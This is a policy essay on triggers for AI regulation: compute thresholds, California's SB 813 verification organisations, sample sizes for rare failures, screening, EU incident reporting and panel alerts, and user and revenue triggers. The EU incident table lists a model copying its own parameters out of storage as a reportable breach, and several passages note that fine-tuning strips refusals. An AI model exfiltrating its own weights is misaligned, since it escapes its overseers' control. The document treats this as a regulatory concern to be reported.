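Bommasani and colleagues report that AI companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so researchers with no contract risk losing their accounts or being sued if they look for faults. They discuss a legal safe harbour like the one that protects people who test computer security in good faith. A safe harbour would be a cheap way to get more tests of widely used small models, because thousands of people are willing to do them.

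California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, is meant to create a supply of trustworthy testers. By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider their expertise, their methods and their independence from the companies they assess. These organisations may charge developers market rates, but payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an organisation that has conflicts of interest or misrepresents its work. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

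SB 813 supplies only one of the six parts of a trigger, the measurer. It does not name a dangerous behaviour, set a level or impose a duty on developers, and it expressly does not require anyone to hire a verification organisation. If a model harms someone and the case goes to court, an audit that follows the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive. That gives developers some reason to get an audit, though the companies with the worst products will probably be the least interested.

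The law has no compute threshold, however, so a designated organisation could assess a small companion chatbot as readily as a frontier model. Hyperdimensional recommended something similar in 2024, when it proposed replacing compute triggers for regulating models with voluntary testing standards and changes to existing law. California has kept the compute threshold in SB 53 and added the voluntary testers alongside it. If legislators later want to require tests of certain small models, they will already have a list of organisations qualified to run those tests.

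### How many trials a test needs

Tendency tests often miss rare failures, a statistical problem that capability tests mostly avoid. If a model fails once in 10,000 conversations, a test with 1,000 conversations will find no failures about 90% of the time. The harm may still be large, because a popular service handles millions of conversations a day.

Suppose a model's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is:

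(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives, when p is small:

p ≈ 3 / n

A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were higher, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The table applies this to a model with 10 million uses a day.

| Trials with no failures | Highest rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate |
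|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The companion chatbot in the invented rule could pass its test of 30,000 conversations and still fail 1,000 times a day. The true failure rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that.

Because the rule allows no failures, it can also reject a model that is safe enough. A model that fails once in 100,000 conversations is ten times safer than the test requires, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000. A longer test that allows a few failures works better. With 100,000 conversations and up to four failures allowed, that model would fail the test only 0.4% of the time, and a model that fails once in 10,000 conversations would pass only 3% of the time.

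Letting developers retake the test weakens either version. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-conversation test by luck. If its developer submits ten slight variants of the model, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A regulator could prevent this by using new conversations each time and counting earlier results from similar models.

Running the trials can be cheap. At 2,000 tokens per conversation and $1 per million tokens, 30,000 conversations would cost $60. Checking the answers costs more. A person who spent two minutes on each conversation would need 1,000 hours, so testers would normally use another model to grade the answers and have people check a sample. If the grading model misses half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n, and testers need 60,000 conversations with no detected failures to rule out a failure rate of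 1 in 10,000.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A tester who tries thirty thousand rewordings of ten questions learns about little more than those ten questions. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons is harder, because each test may require weeks of work by human participants and nobody can repeat it thousands of times. For such hazards, testers look for evidence that the model has the ability rather than trying to estimate a tiny failure rate.

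### Screening a thousand small models

Perhaps the most practical objection to behaviour-based triggers is that testing every small model would cost too much. Screening partly addresses this by using a cheap test to select models for an expensive one, as doctors do when they look for rare diseases.

Suppose a regulator screens 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous. The test flags 90% of the dangerous models (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of the safe ones (its specificity).

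| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe models | About 50 | About 940 | 990 |
| Total | About 59 | About 941 | 1,000 |

The test catches nine of the ten dangerous models, but only about 15% of the models it flags are dangerous, because safe models are so much more common. If 100 of the 1,000 models were dangerous, the same test would flag 90 of them and 45 safe models, so two-thirds of the flagged models would be dangerous.

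A flag from such a test should therefore lead to a fuller test, because a ban based on the flag alone would be unfair to about 50 developers. If the second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first test's, about eight dangerous models and two or three safe ones will fail both. The regulator then misses two dangerous models instead of one but restricts far fewer safe ones.

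Screening also saves money. If the first test costs $1,000 per model and the second $100,000, testing all 1,000 models and then retesting the 59 flagged ones costs about $6.9 million. Giving every model the second test would cost $100 million.

The regulator could cut testing costs further by grouping related models. Variants of one base model share most of its abilities, so one expensive capability test could often cover them all, unless a variant had extra training on dangerous material. Each variant would still need the cheap tendency test, because fine-tuning can easily remove refusals.

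The EU code also lets a developer skip some of the testing for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The model must score no higher on light benchmarks than a reference model that has already passed, and the developer must know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. The second condition is essential for distilled models, which usually score below their teacher on tests of ability but may lack its refusals.

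The objection therefore applies to full evaluations but mostly not to light automated ones, which a regulator could run on a few thousand models a year for a few million dollars. That screening would still not cover every add-on that anonymous users upload, and someone would have to build tests that reach 90% sensitivity.

### Incident reports and monitoring

After release, a model's record in use can reveal rare failures that no practical test would find. If a model is used 10 million times a day, a failure that happens once in 10 million uses should occur about once a day. But it will only appear in the record if someone notices and reports it.

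The EU code sets deadlines for a first report to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own parameters out of storage | 5 days |
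| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The period starts when the developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that the model was involved. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Unlike California's law, the code covers a serious break-in even if no one is injured, so an event like the one at Hugging Face would probably be reportable.

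A report becomes a trigger when it leads to further duties. Under the code, a serious incident or near miss can undermine the developer's case that the model's risks are acceptable. The developer must then redo the risk assessment and may have to restrict the model. Incidents and capability findings can also support the same response. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the Hugging Face incident and the finding about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards.

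Legislators who want such a system must decide which events count, what a report must contain, who has to file one and who may see it. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of US aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports for the aviation regulator. Confidentiality makes people more willing to admit mistakes. A similar system for AI could require reports from companies and accept them from users, although the regulator would need enough staff to separate serious reports from mistaken ones.

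Monitoring can find problems before anyone complains. The code suggests collecting user feedback, paying people to report faults, and searching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Developers can also examine a sample of conversations, with privacy protections. If a model fails once in 10,000 conversations and its developer checks 1% of 10 million daily conversations, each day's sample will contain about ten failures.

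Incident triggers can still prevent much of the everyday harm a model would cause, even though they apply only after someone has been hurt. Model B in the earlier invented example causes harm 20,000 times a year, or about 55 times a day. Suppose victims report one case in 20, and the trigger applies after 100 reports. It would then apply after 36 or 37 days, when about 2,000 people have been harmed. If the developer needs another 30 days to fix the fault, the total reaches about 3,600, and the rule prevents the other 16,400 or so cases that year.

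The objection holds for catastrophes, because there may be no second case to prevent. Reports of near misses help only if the catastrophe gives some warning. A law against extreme hazards therefore needs a capability trigger that applies before release, while a law against frequent, smaller harms can rely much more on incident triggers.

### Alerts from the EU's scientific panel

The EU also allows independent experts to start an investigation, which could reach a model far below 10²⁵ FLOP. On June 1, 2026, the Commission announced the 60 members of a scientific panel that advises the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the panel can issue a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal conditions for systemic risk.

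An alert allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes, but does not itself impose duties on the developer. The Commission may also designate the model as a systemic risk, based on criteria such as its number of users. The developer then has the same duties as if the model were above the compute threshold.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. A simple majority of the panel's members (31 of 60) must approve an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act on the alert or close it. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information first. If the panel needs documents from a developer for one of its tasks, a third of its members must support the request, and the Office can refuse it.

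These hurdles protect developers from careless accusations, since an alert could damage a company even if it proved unfounded. They also make the alert a slow way to deal with thousands of small models. Panel members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation provides payment only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so such work is apparently unpaid. The panel will probably concentrate on a few prominent cases. These could include a popular companion chatbot, if its model is general-purpose and someone gives the panel good evidence about it.

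### Why open-weight models escape most triggers

Most triggers after release depend on the developer being able to change the model and see how people use it, which it cannot do with downloaded copies. If someone uses a downloaded copy to make a sexual deepfake of a classmate, the period for reporting the incident may never begin, because the developer is unlikely to hear of it and police who find the picture may not be able to tell which model produced it.

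Duties such as withdrawing a model also work poorly, because they don't affect the copies people already have. Anonymous models pose a further problem for the scientific panel, because its qualified alerts must include a contact point for the provider.

Tendency tests before release are of limited use for these models, since anyone can fine-tune a copy to remove its refusals. A good result still protects ordinary users who run the model unchanged, but it is weak evidence about deliberate misuse. To address misuse, a regulator needs a capability trigger that applies before release, and testers should try to remove the safeguards before they measure capability. The EU code has a related requirement that safeguards withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer plans to distribute the model.

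Websites that distribute open-weight models can provide some of the missing information. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies hosting models for download could publish download counts, and that companies running models for others could report the number of users or requests. They note that developers scored only 15% on average for openness about their models' effects in a 2024 index. Download counts are a rough guide to exposure, since one copy may serve a single hobbyist or a commercial app with a million users.

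A law could also give hosting sites some of the duties, such as testing a model once it becomes popular or removing variants whose only purpose is to imitate a real person without consent. The deepfake variants that Hawkins and colleagues found show that sites apply their own rules unevenly without outside enforcement. Better enforcement would reduce the number of new copies and make harmful models harder for casual users to find, but it would do little about people who already have copies.

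## Rules that combine compute with other triggers

Legislators can combine a compute threshold with other conditions, using "and" or "or". California's strictest duties apply only to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and earns more than $500 million a year. In the EU, a model enters the strict tier if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP or if the European Commission designates it.

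Suppose 60% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones meet each of two conditions, and the conditions' errors are independent. A law that requires both conditions covers 36% of the dangerous models and 1% of the harmless ones. A law that requires either condition covers 84% of the dangerous models and 19% of the harmless ones. Adding a revenue requirement to a compute threshold therefore exempts some developers, but it doesn't help a regulator find a dangerous model below the threshold. To cover that model, the law needs an alternative condition that models can meet without reaching the compute threshold.

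### Users and the rest of Annex XIII

*Article 51* of the AI Act (European Commission) lets the Commission designate a general-purpose model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII (reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII* and by the Future of Life Institute).

| Annex XIII criterion | Small model it could help to identify |
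|---|---|
| Number of parameters | None |
| Quality or size of the training data | One trained on unusually good data, such as a stronger model's answers |
| Training compute, or estimates of cost, time or energy | None |
| Types of input and output, such as biological sequences | A biological model |
| Test results, adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | A distilled model or a small agent |
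| Reach in the EU market, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users | A model built into many companies' products |
| Number of registered end-users | A companion chatbot |

The European Commission accepts that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risk because of their reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks). Its AI Act Service Desk adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

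Popularity alone may not be enough to designate a model as posing systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets the Act as requiring both such capabilities and an actual systemic risk. On that reading, the provider of a mediocre model with 20 million users could challenge a designation. The Commission could reply that Article 51 mentions equivalent impact as well as equivalent capabilities, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

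*Article 52* requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. A search of official pages in early December 2026 found no designation of a model below 10²⁵ FLOP. If the Commission designates one, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new and detailed reasons.

The compute threshold still affects how closely the AI Office examines a company. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, and asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

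The argument for counting users is that some harms matter mainly when they are repeated across many people. If a model gives slightly worse career advice to women, one conversation does little damage, but 50 million could affect pay across a country. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure a model's reach so that regulators can use it to classify models, in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*. They wrote the study for the Commission's research centre, but it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

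There are also good arguments against using the number of users as a trigger. A safe translation app with 50 million users would face the same duties as an unsafe chatbot with as many. The count would also miss people, because a single business customer may have a million users whom the model's developer never sees, and nobody registers to run a downloaded model at home. Nor does the number of users indicate the risk of catastrophic misuse, since one user may be enough to cause it.

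### A biological model outside the definition

Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but the Commission may be unable to apply that criterion to the models it seems to describe. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examined ESM3, a family of protein-design models with 1.4 billion to 98 billion parameters. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, while the larger ones are available only through a filtered online service.

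But the Commission can designate a model only if it is general-purpose. Its guidelines suggest two signs of this: training compute above 10²³ FLOP and the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. They give models of physical systems as an example of what falls outside the definition. ESM3 generates proteins, so it probably doesn't qualify. However, the Act's recitals say that a model shows significant generality if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, which supports counting ESM3 as general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

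They think access to ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, though they call this a subjective judgement. They also acknowledge that other researchers doubt that current biological tools add much to the real-world risk. Legislators who want to cover such models can write a separate rule for biological models without changing the definition of "general-purpose".

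### Revenue, spending and size

Revenue thresholds, by contrast, are meant to spare companies that can't afford to comply. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, defend such thresholds on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups and would benefit from lighter rules for them. They argue that a company with substantial revenue can hire lawyers and auditors, whereas a startup may spend heavily on training long before it earns anything.

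Their best argument is that cost thresholds, the main alternative, are ambiguous when several developers contribute to one model, because the model's cost depends on whose work counts. They estimate that the final training run for DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student model cost under $1,000, but that all the related research at DeepSeek and Meta cost closer to $1 billion. A law with a $100 million threshold could cover or exempt that model depending on the accounting.

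Revenue is easier to audit, but which companies a revenue threshold covers depends largely on the figure chosen. Appenzeller and Perault mention a Texas proposal's $100 billion threshold, which they think would still separate startups from large providers. It would have exempted both OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. They criticise a Colorado proposal's $5 million threshold because it would cover many startups.

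Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A companion chatbot that earns $2 a year from each of its 20 million users has annual revenue of $40 million, less than a tenth of California's threshold. A laboratory could spend $2 billion on research and train a frontier model before it had any customers.

In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed entity-based regulation, which regulates a developer as a whole instead of each of its models separately. The law would select developers by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research. This suits risks that arise from how a company works, such as poor security or careless internal use of unreleased models. A spending trigger would also cover a developer that reached the frontier with every model below the compute threshold, but it wouldn't cover a distilled model from a three-person company.

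Bommasani and colleagues advise against thresholds based on developer size alone. That seems right for a law meant to address dangerous models, since a small company can train or modify one and a large company may use AI only for routine tasks such as processing invoices. Size is more useful for deciding how much a developer should have to do or pay for once other evidence shows that its model needs attention.

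### Bans on a use

Regulators can ban a use of AI without deciding which models are risky. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). According to the European Commission, this is one of nine practices that the AI Act now bans.

The European Union's ban covers apps built to produce such images, as well as any system that lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without significant technical modification. It applies regardless of training compute, whether the system is a tiny image generator or a frontier model.

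The ban suits a harm that nearly everyone can recognise. It would work less well for bad medical advice or emotional dependence on a chatbot, where the same system helps some people and hurts others. Legislators also have to know about a harm before they can ban it.

Two gaps limit the ban's effect on small open-weight models. First, the ban applies to AI systems, and the European Commission explains that a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. Someone who uploads only a fine-tuned add-on could therefore argue that they have not supplied a system. Second, the ban on use applies to "deployers", which excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. If a teenager at home made a fake image of a classmate, only other laws would apply.

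Enforcement may also be uneven. The AI Office handles systems built into very large online platforms, but national authorities handle many others. Gao reports that by March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points, which were due by August 2025.

### Five models under five rules

This example compares the rules on five imaginary models. The frontier model and the efficient model are equally capable, have 100 million users each, and come from developers that earn more than $500 million a year. The efficient model's developer has never trained a larger model. The distilled model was trained on the frontier model's answers, and anyone can download it. The biological model has a few thousand users. The companion chatbot has 20 million users, and its operator made it by fine-tuning someone else's base model.

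The distillation clause covers any model distilled from one trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It sets no minimum cost, so it is broader than the clause New York dropped. The capability trigger concerns serious cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The user trigger applies to services with more than 10 million registered users. "Yes" means strict duties apply to the model or service.

| Model | 10²⁶ and $500 million revenue | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ or distilled | Capability trigger | User trigger |
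|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Efficient model, 6 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distilled open-weight model, 5 × 10²³ | No | No | Yes, if the regulator learns who the teacher was | Only if it kept the dangerous ability | No; nobody can count its users |
| Biological model, 2 × 10²⁴ | No | No | No | Yes, if the tests cover biological design | No |
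| Companion chatbot, base model of 5 × 10²³ | No | No | No | No | Yes |

No single rule covers all five models. The revenue condition makes no difference here, because the compute threshold of 10²⁶ already excludes four of them. The capability trigger can cover up to four models, but it misses the companion chatbot, which is dangerous because of how it tends to treat vulnerable people.

A capability trigger and a user trigger could together cover all five without a compute threshold. A compute threshold would still help developers know in advance whether to prepare for expensive tests.

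The companion chatbot also shows why a user trigger should apply to the service and not only to the underlying model. Under the Commission's one-third rule, the chatbot's operator would become a model provider only if its fine-tuning used more than about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Otherwise, a designation under Annex XIII would put the duties on the company that made the base model, which may know nothing about the teenagers using the chatbot.

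### A combined design

A law could cover all five by starting with compute and adding other triggers for the strict tier. Each step below has its own duties.

| Step | What it covers | Main duty | Newly covered | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the regulator and run full capability tests | Frontier and efficient models | The developer, with public help for small firms |
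| 2. Overrides | Models built for listed biological tasks; students and modified versions of models from step 1 | A quick screening test, then full tests if it raises a concern | Biological and distilled models | The developer |
| 3. Exposure | Services, according to their number of users | Tests of harmful tendencies, and protections for users | Companion chatbot | The service's operator |
| 4. Incidents | Any model or service | Report the harm, fix the fault and accept restrictions if necessary | Whatever the other steps missed | Victims at first, then the operator and the regulator |

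The first step is a compute threshold of 10²⁵, which covers the efficient model that 10²⁶ would miss. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, the efficient model cost about $42 million to train, so a $1 million set of tests would add about 2.4%. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 77 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2026, so testing all of them at that price would cost $77 million.

This design has no revenue exemption, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's income. Instead, the government would pay part of the testing bill for firms below a revenue limit. That would answer much of Sacks's objection about small developers, though testing would still take up their time. If a large model had fallen far behind its rivals, its developer could rebut the presumption of risk, as EU law allows.

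The second step is to add overrides, which chemical law has long used for substances that are dangerous in small amounts. For biological models, the law should list tasks, such as predicting which mutations would help a virus escape immunity, instead of setting another compute threshold that efficient models could fall below. Biologists would need to update the list regularly, and developers of harmless research tools would sometimes have to show that it shouldn't cover their tools.

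Developers of derived models would have to declare any covered model whose parameters or answers they used. The regulator could then apply methods like those in *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, a study written for the Commission. It suggests comparing the capabilities or individual answers of the modified and original models, or using proxies such as the amount of fine-tuning compute and data. Comparing answers is the better choice here because a developer can remove a model's refusals with very little compute.

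The screening should cover safety as well as ability. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study for the Commission, proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that combines the two, although it notes that safety benchmarks are still in development. A distilled model that scored slightly below its teacher on ability but complied with most of the requests its teacher refuses would then get a full test.

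The compute used to train the distilled model cost about $350,000. A $1,000 screening test would add about 0.3% to that, but a $100,000 full test would add 29%, so a false alarm from the screening test would be expensive for a small developer. Some developers would hide the teacher's identity to avoid the test. The owners of large models could help by reporting mass distillation when they detect it, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

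The third step would base duties on exposure, measured by the number of users. Duties would increase in bands so that a growing company didn't face them all at once. A service with 100,000 users might need only a working complaints channel. At 1 million, it would also have to test for harmful tendencies every year and publish the results. Above 10 million, it would need outside testers, regular reports on use and complaints, and protections for children.

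Suppose the top band costs the companion chatbot's operator $2 million a year. That is 10 cents per user, or 5% of revenue if each user brings in $2. The operator could pass the cost on through higher prices or more advertising. A safe translation app of the same size would also have to pay, so the law should let a service with good results move to lighter tests.

**Step 4** adds an incident trigger for services the first three steps would miss, such as a small companion service that treats its 50,000 users badly. The trigger would bring the service under the law after one serious case or a set number of confirmed complaints. The people hurt before then would suffer most from the delay.

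The regulator would also have to find out about incidents without relying on the companies responsible. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to Gao. The AI Office now has a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models.

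### What would still escape

The largest remaining gap is the anonymous release of open-weight models. If the distilled model's developer uploaded the parameters under a false name and disappeared, nobody would declare the teacher model or pay for the screening. A regulator would have no service whose users it could count and nobody it could order to fix the model.

Controls on how people use a model have a similar limit. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use and found that commercial technology already exists for 15, assuming a cooperative operator and users without advanced skills. Fine-tuning removes controls built into a model, but controls run by an outside platform can survive it.

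Hosting sites are therefore the most promising place to act. Besides testing popular models, a site could require uploaders to verify their identity before it distributed their models widely. Screening every model would be expensive, since 10,000 new models a month at $1,000 each would cost $10 million a month. Some uploaders would move to sites in other countries, and people could still share files directly.

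The design would also miss a dangerous model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP if a company kept it for internal use, because outsiders would see neither its abilities nor its mistakes. It would miss pairs of models, too, if they are dangerous only in combination.

### The case for a single number

A critic could accept everything in the table of five models and still prefer a plain compute threshold. Under the combined design, a developer would have to determine how much compute it had used and whether its model was on a list, had a covered teacher or might become popular. Each answer could lead to a dispute with the regulator. Large companies can pay lawyers to handle those disputes, so the more complicated rule could favour them even if it was meant to protect startups.

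The errors also add up. If each of the four steps wrongly caught 5% of harmless models, and the errors were independent, the law would impose some duty on almost a fifth of all harmless models, compared with 5% under a single threshold with the same error rate.

A simple definition is also easier for other governments to copy. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the approach shared by California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a de facto national standard. If each state wrote its own list of biological tasks and bands for user numbers, a company might have to comply with dozens of versions.

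Simple rules also have drawbacks. When California legislators debated SB 1047, which combined a compute threshold with a $100 million cost test, critics warned that a rule nobody could update might cover routine development and miss capable smaller models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Regulators can correct the combined design in more ways, but only if they have enough staff to do so.

The critic's argument is strongest for a law aimed only at catastrophes, especially where the regulator is small. Such a law could use just the first step and the biological list, without the user bands. The argument is much weaker for a law meant to protect the companion chatbot's users, because any compute threshold low enough to cover that service would also cover thousands of harmless models trained with similar compute.
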